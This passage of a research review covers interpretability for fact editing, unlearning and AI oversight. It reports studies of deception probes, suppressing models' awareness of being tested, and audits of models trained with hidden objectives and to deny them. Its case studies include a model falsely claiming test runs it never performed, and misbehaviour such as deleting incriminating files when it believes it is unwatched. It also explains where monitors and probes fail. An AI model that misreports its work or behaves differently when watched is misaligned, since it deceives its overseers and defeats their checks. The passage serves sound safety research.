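| What else will the change affect? | The component's functional role on all the inputs that activate it |
| Can the rest of the model restore the old behaviour? | The causal importance of other components, measured with the edit in place |
| Will the edit hold on new phrasing? | Functional role: whether other phrasings use the same component |

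Role and importance together help determine whether another component will restore a behavior after an edit. In the toy network, B has the same role as A, which suggests that B might restore the behavior when A is removed. Ablating B after removing A confirms this. Backup heads in the IOI circuit cause the same problem when an editor removes only the name movers.

### Side effects and an edit made by hand

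A component can be essential for a fact and still be a bad place to edit, because it may serve many other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms tested, unlearning the target did less damage to other knowledge in models that represented different knowledge more separately.

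Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into subcomponents and chose one to edit based on its functional role. Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers rewrote one of the six so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

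If the subcomponent reads direction V and writes direction U, it adds U × (V·x) to the residual stream on input x. The edit kept V and replaced U with −αu, where u is the direction that raises the logit of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because V·x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. With α = 3 and V·x = −2, the edited subcomponent adds 6u.

The researchers knew from the subcomponent's role when the edit would take effect, and they could choose the new output freely. They didn't need to know how much the model had depended on the old output. An edit meant to stop the model from producing emoticons would be harder, because the other five subcomponents might still promote them.

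The edit was compared with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. Both changed the same weight matrix. Side effects were measured by how much the model's other predictions changed.

| LoRA training examples | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects across the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

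Editing by role was therefore competitive only when training examples were scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the example cherry-picked, because they looked for a task with a few subcomponents dedicated to it. The example shows that a role can be precise enough to guide an edit, but not that it usually will be.

### Edits that hold on new phrasing

An edit can work on one prompt and fail on a paraphrase. When Park and Jo edited 500 facts in LLaDA, 91% of the edits worked on the original prompts but only 56% on paraphrases. In Dream the figures were 97% and 51%.

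Choosing a good location may not be enough to make an edit work, even on the original prompt. In another test, 92% of edits to LLaDA worked with one-token answers, but only 27% worked with four-token answers. In Llama 3, a comparable left-to-right model, the figure fell only from 98% to 89%. The method had optimised LLaDA's edits with the whole answer masked, but LLaDA writes a long answer in stages, so the edit also has to work when part of the answer is already visible. Editing the same layers but including such partial answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers to 73%.

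Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that editors should choose components by their role in recall. In their account, which builds on earlier research, some MLPs look up a fact and add it to the representation of the subject, and later components extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select the extraction components. Editing those components may change the answer in one format but leave the fact available to components that produce answers in other formats.

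To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the components that affect the answer directly, then looked for the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components. The second procedure still measures causal importance, but for an intermediate step in a proposed mechanism.

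They then fine-tuned only the selected components to change athletes' sports, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on the new answer was more than 40 points higher than with edits to components chosen by other methods. On the more varied facts, lookup edits also generalised better to paraphrases and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. But when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well.

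### Whether the old knowledge can return

Guo and colleagues also tested whether their edits had removed the original facts. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy after lookup edits, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. After edits chosen by output effects, probes on early layers still predicted the true sport almost perfectly.

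The retraining result is stronger evidence than the probing result, because the researchers had already used similar probes to choose the lookup layers. However, the retraining result comes from only one of their tasks, because the facts in the others were either too easy or too hard to relearn for a useful comparison.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a similar gap between what a model outputs and what its parameters store. They identified value vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating the vectors, however, removed the associated knowledge.

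These results seem to conflict with the finding by Lee and colleagues that the true location offers no advantage. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to store invented people's personal details in known sets of weights, then measured which weights each unlearning method changed. A score of 1 means a method's changes perfectly distinguish the weights that store the details from the others, and 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. A method given the true location and restricted to changing those weights scored about 0.91.

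Next, they fine-tuned the models on details of other people and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details came back. For email addresses, the method that used the location leaked least. For phone and driver's licence numbers, it did no better than SimNPO, the best of the existing methods. The two methods used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference for email addresses.

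Lee and colleagues compared the models immediately after unlearning, without retraining them. Changing weights anywhere in the model may suppress an answer, but changing the weights that hold it may be more likely to keep it from returning after retraining. I think this is the most plausible way to reconcile the two papers. Applying one objective to the true region and to a random one, then retraining both models, would settle it. Both papers also artificially placed the knowledge in known locations, and Boglioni and colleagues warn that ordinary training may not store memories so locally.

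Locations can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that MLP circuits for factual knowledge mostly stay in place during further training, while circuits made mainly of attention heads tend to move to other components. If so, someone who locates a skill before fine-tuning and edits the model afterward may change components that no longer perform it.

Developers can avoid the search by fixing the location during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method that trains a model to keep unwanted knowledge in designated weights, so that developers can remove it later. After removal, fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the knowledge, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had undergone RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, recovered it within 50 steps.

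Making a model resistant to relearning doesn't always require knowing where the knowledge is stored. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning and trains a new, randomly initialised model to imitate it. The new model behaves the same way but relearns the forgotten material much more slowly, probably because it copies the first model's outputs without inheriting the weights in which the old knowledge survived.

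## Which notion oversight needs

Someone who edits a model can check the edit by running the model and reading its answer. But people who oversee a model often have to judge behaviour they can't observe, such as what it would have done outside a test. Oversight involves several tasks that need different evidence about components.

| Task | Example | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a model represents something | Flagging a claim that the model represents as made up | A signal that stays reliable on the inputs the monitor will receive |
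| Explaining why it acted | Finding out whether it refused a request because it detected a test | Functional role and causal importance, on that input |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Judging whether a sycophancy detector will work when users are right | Functional role, and the range of inputs over which it holds |
| Showing that a harmful tendency is gone | Checking that a model will no longer destroy evidence | Causal importance of what remains, under many conditions |

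### Detecting what a model represents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no tools for running code. Anthropic read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a written description. One description, from the point where the model wrote about the test runs, was "never actually ran it in the session".

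This reading is useful for catching false reports whether or not the representation influenced the report. The reading would still have been correct if ablating the representation had left the report unchanged.

Most research on detecting deception uses linear probes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on concealed insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused their training design on Llama-3.1-8B. Each training pair used the same true statement, cut off before its end, with two different system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. The probes used only the activations on the statement.

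The table shows the best AUROC on each test set. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive example ranks above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test set | What differs between deceptive and honest examples | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New facts in the training format | The system prompt's description of the assistant | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | The situation described in the system prompt | 0.992 |
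| Roleplaying | The assistant's answer | 0.706 |

In the first two sets, the assistant's words are identical in both versions, so a probe can succeed by detecting a context that makes the answer deceptive. The Roleplaying set requires the probe to tell a lie from an honest answer in the same scenario. The Apollo probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on this set. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but they didn't test a larger model.

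They also tested whether the probes' directions affect the model by adding each direction to the activations on an honest transcript and asking the model whether the assistant had been deceptive. A score of 1 means the answer moved all the way to the model's usual answer for deceptive transcripts. With a push of twice the average gap between the two classes, the direction joining the class averages scored 1.53 on new facts in the training format. The direction from logistic regression, which learns a boundary between the classes, scored only 0.13. On AI Liar it scored −0.087, which means it moved the answer slightly the wrong way. Yet logistic regression was the best detector on the two unfamiliar sets combined, at 0.722.

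A direction can therefore be useful to a monitor even if it has little effect on the model. This doesn't mean that good detectors always have weak effects, as the pattern reversed for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers using the class averages, which may have favoured the direction based on them. Neither direction made the model's own writing much more deceptive.

A monitor's signal may stop tracking the behaviour it is meant to detect. In the toy network C × min(1, A + B), the extra unit D copies the input perfectly but feeds into nothing. If a new kind of input activated A but not D, the output would be 1 and a monitor on D would miss it. Choosing a causally important unit doesn't solve the problem. Unit C is essential but never varies, so it detects nothing, and a monitor on A would miss cases in which only B was active.

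A probe with a perfect score may also be detecting something other than deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about others, such as science and history. The probe scored 1.000 on every combination, with 12 facts per subject. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the single template used to elicit all the lies.

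*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. If different probes detect different things, "deception probe" is too broad a label for any of them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier probes as strong in several settings but not robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

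### Whether behaviour depends on test awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. Asking the model whether it has detected one is a poor check because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself suggests a test. A probe can show that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but only an intervention can show whether its behaviour depends on that distinction.

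Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports such an experiment on 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. The model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were learned features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

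Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour.

The control is good evidence that the misbehaviour didn't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. The evidence is weaker for the four prompt-based directions, whose strengths Anthropic did not match to the random features. The 8–9% rate of misalignment was the highest among 14 directions, and Anthropic had tuned the strengths to produce large effects without making the output incoherent. The result shows that suppression can change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary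 use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of a proposal for more pragmatic interpretability research, nevertheless calls 8% a more realistic rate of misalignment.

Anthropic's later system cards mostly report small effects, which vary with the behaviour:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a wider set of tests, including deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour.
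- For Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary.
- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations could largely tell tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

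The Sonnet 5 result is another case where information can be read from the model but has little effect on its behaviour. The Mythos Preview result shows why a claim about dependence has to specify which behaviour is involved, since an overseer who had measured only deception might have concluded that test awareness hardly mattered.

### What the suppressed components do

Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that the suppressed direction represents test awareness. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might make the model respond cautiously to dubious requests in general. Suppressing it could then cause misbehaviour without changing whether the model detects a test. Suppressing random features as a control can't rule this out, because few of them would affect that caution.

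*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) shows that the effect of amplifying a feature can be weak evidence for the feature's label. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, amplifying features related to sycophancy increased test awareness about as much as amplifying features related to scheming did.

Earlier work, including *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that changing a model's test awareness also changes how readily it complies with harmful requests. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) asked whether awareness itself causes this change or whether the components involved in awareness also promote refusal.

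Researchers looked for neurons whose activations differed between sentences in a model's reasoning that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed these neurons at their average activation for the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

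In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. To see whether this was because the model mentioned tests less often, Feng and colleagues looked only at questions where it mentioned no test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 54.5%.

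They then compared three conditions:

1. Run the model normally.
2. Fix the neurons.
3. Fix the neurons, but preserve what the affected layers write along a direction known to promote refusal.

Suppose the model refuses 60% of requests in the first condition, 50% in the second and 55% in the third. Preserving the refusal component recovers 5 of the 10 points lost, so half of the drop came from that component. In the real experiment, the component accounted for 48–57% of the drop. Losing the remarks about tests accounted for at most 4–10%, and the data were compatible with no effect. The remaining 39–47% could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other changes inside the model.

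"Test-awareness neurons" is therefore an incomplete label, because the same neurons also directly promote refusal. An overseer who saw refusals fall after suppressing these neurons could easily overestimate how much the model's good behaviour depended on detecting a test. The exact shares are less certain, because Feng and colleagues ran this analysis on only one model and measured the refusal component with the rest of the intervention in place. Removing only that component from the intact model might give a different figure.

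The same overlap could explain part of the Sonnet 4.5 result. A more informative control would be to suppress directions for general caution, matched in strength, and check whether misbehaviour rises as much.

### Explaining why a model acted

An explanation of a particular action needs evidence from that case. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to separate three questions: whether researchers can predict refusal from the activations, whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, and what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Answering one question doesn't answer the next, and explaining a single action requires an answer to the third.

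The readings in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show why knowing what a model represents isn't enough to explain its behaviour. In some transcripts, the activations indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, they indicated that it represented the environment as fake, and it took an unauthorised action. Detecting a test is consistent with both outcomes, so it can't explain either without an account of how later components used that information. In other cases, the readings suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before reasoning at length about whether to take it, in which case the written reasoning did not produce the decision.

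A researcher could test such an explanation by changing the representation in that transcript and checking whether the action changes. If it does, the action depended on the representation. The explanation could still be right if the action stays the same, because another component might have done the same job. That part of the system card reports no such tests for its readings, so the explanations they suggest are promising but unconfirmed.

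Audits of models with planted behaviours come closest to a test with a known answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on models trained to have a hidden objective. They gave each version of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training against confession, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

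| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Best tool that uses only prompts and outputs | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Five tools that use a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned it from example conversations.

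Internal evidence may still be useful for audits despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or didn't turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better. Three of the tools also read activations on only 50 general prompts, which might not have triggered a behaviour that appears in special circumstances.

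An investigator can learn from a model's answers alone that it favours one country, without knowing which components are responsible. To show that this loyalty caused a particular answer, the investigator would have to find what carries it inside the model and change that while the model produces the answer. AuditBench doesn't score this step, so a high score would show that an auditor can find out what a model tends to do, but not why it gave a particular answer.

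### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Some researchers doubt that oversight requires knowing a component's functional role. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six orientations in the field. Its supporters judge methods by measurable results on stand-in tasks rather than by how well they explain a model. On this view, if a probe reliably predicts harmful answers, a developer can use it without knowing what the underlying components do.

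This position is reasonable when new inputs resemble the test inputs. It is also much easier to check than a claim about mechanism, since a developer can count the monitor's mistakes. The objection is that oversight matters most when inputs change, and past accuracy doesn't show which changes are safe. The fall from 0.992 on AI Liar to 0.706 on Roleplaying shows how large the problem can be. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can help specify when success on a stand-in task should carry over, though they don't reject the pragmatic approach.

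Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes show how a hypothesis about role helps. In their data, a user states a belief, and the assistant's reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. The other class contains corrections and, in 29% of the training examples, honest agreement with a true belief. A probe trained on this data might detect sycophancy or only agreement.

A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above every correction and tie with every honest agreement. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

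0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855

The best probe scored 0.976 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, so it must have detected more than agreement in those examples. On arithmetic questions, the best score was 0.879, which is barely better than detecting agreement alone if that set has a similar mix. A monitor based on agreement would raise false alarms whenever users were right, which could be most of the time in practice. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't compare sycophantic with honest agreement, which would show whether the probe can tell them apart.

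The overall score doesn't show this weakness, but the two accounts of role predict different results on a specific set of inputs. A role label is not a guarantee either, because it is also based on a limited range of text. Developers can use it to choose which new inputs to try first, but they then have to apply the pragmatic standard and measure performance on those inputs.

### Showing that a harmful tendency is gone

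To show that a tendency is gone, a developer has to establish that nothing left in the model will produce it. A small ablation effect in one set of tests isn't enough. Suppose a model takes a harmful action whenever the sum of two components is above 0. Component H always adds 3. Component T adds −4 when it detects a test and 0 otherwise.

| | During a test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3 − 4 = −1, no action | 3 + 0 = 3, harmful action |
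| H ablated | 0 − 4 = −4, no action | 0 + 0 = 0, no action |

Ablating H doesn't change the action in the test, so H seems harmless, but in ordinary use the harmful action depends entirely on H. H would also become dangerous during tests if later training removed T. A researcher who recorded the sum as well as the action would notice H, since ablating it lowers the sum by 3 in both columns.

Sonnet 4.5's results fit this pattern, although the suppression may have done more than remove test awareness. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in 0 of 100 scenarios, which could easily have been taken to mean that it had no tendency to misbehave. One hundred scenarios are also too few to rule out rare misbehavior, since a model that misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 such scenarios would pass all 100 about 90% of the time.

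The measure of success also has to match the tendency. The AuditBench models admitted their hidden behaviours much less often after training against confession, but still showed those behaviours. Feng and colleagues almost eliminated remarks about tests, but this doesn't show that they eliminated awareness of being tested. They also used a probe for unspoken awareness after the model had read a question but before it began to reason. Fixing 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop may not have depended on which neurons they fixed.

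Both notions help in checking a claim that a tendency has been removed from a model. Functional roles suggest where the tendency might survive, for example in components that respond to the same situations or promote the same action. The developer can then measure the causal importance of those components, separately and together, on new kinds of input and while suppressing the model's representations of being tested. As with edited facts, the developer also needs to check whether a little further training brings the behaviour back.

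None of these checks can cover every input, but researchers could measure how often the checks fail. They could take models with planted behaviours, remove the behaviours from some, hide them in others, and test whether the checks distinguish the two groups.
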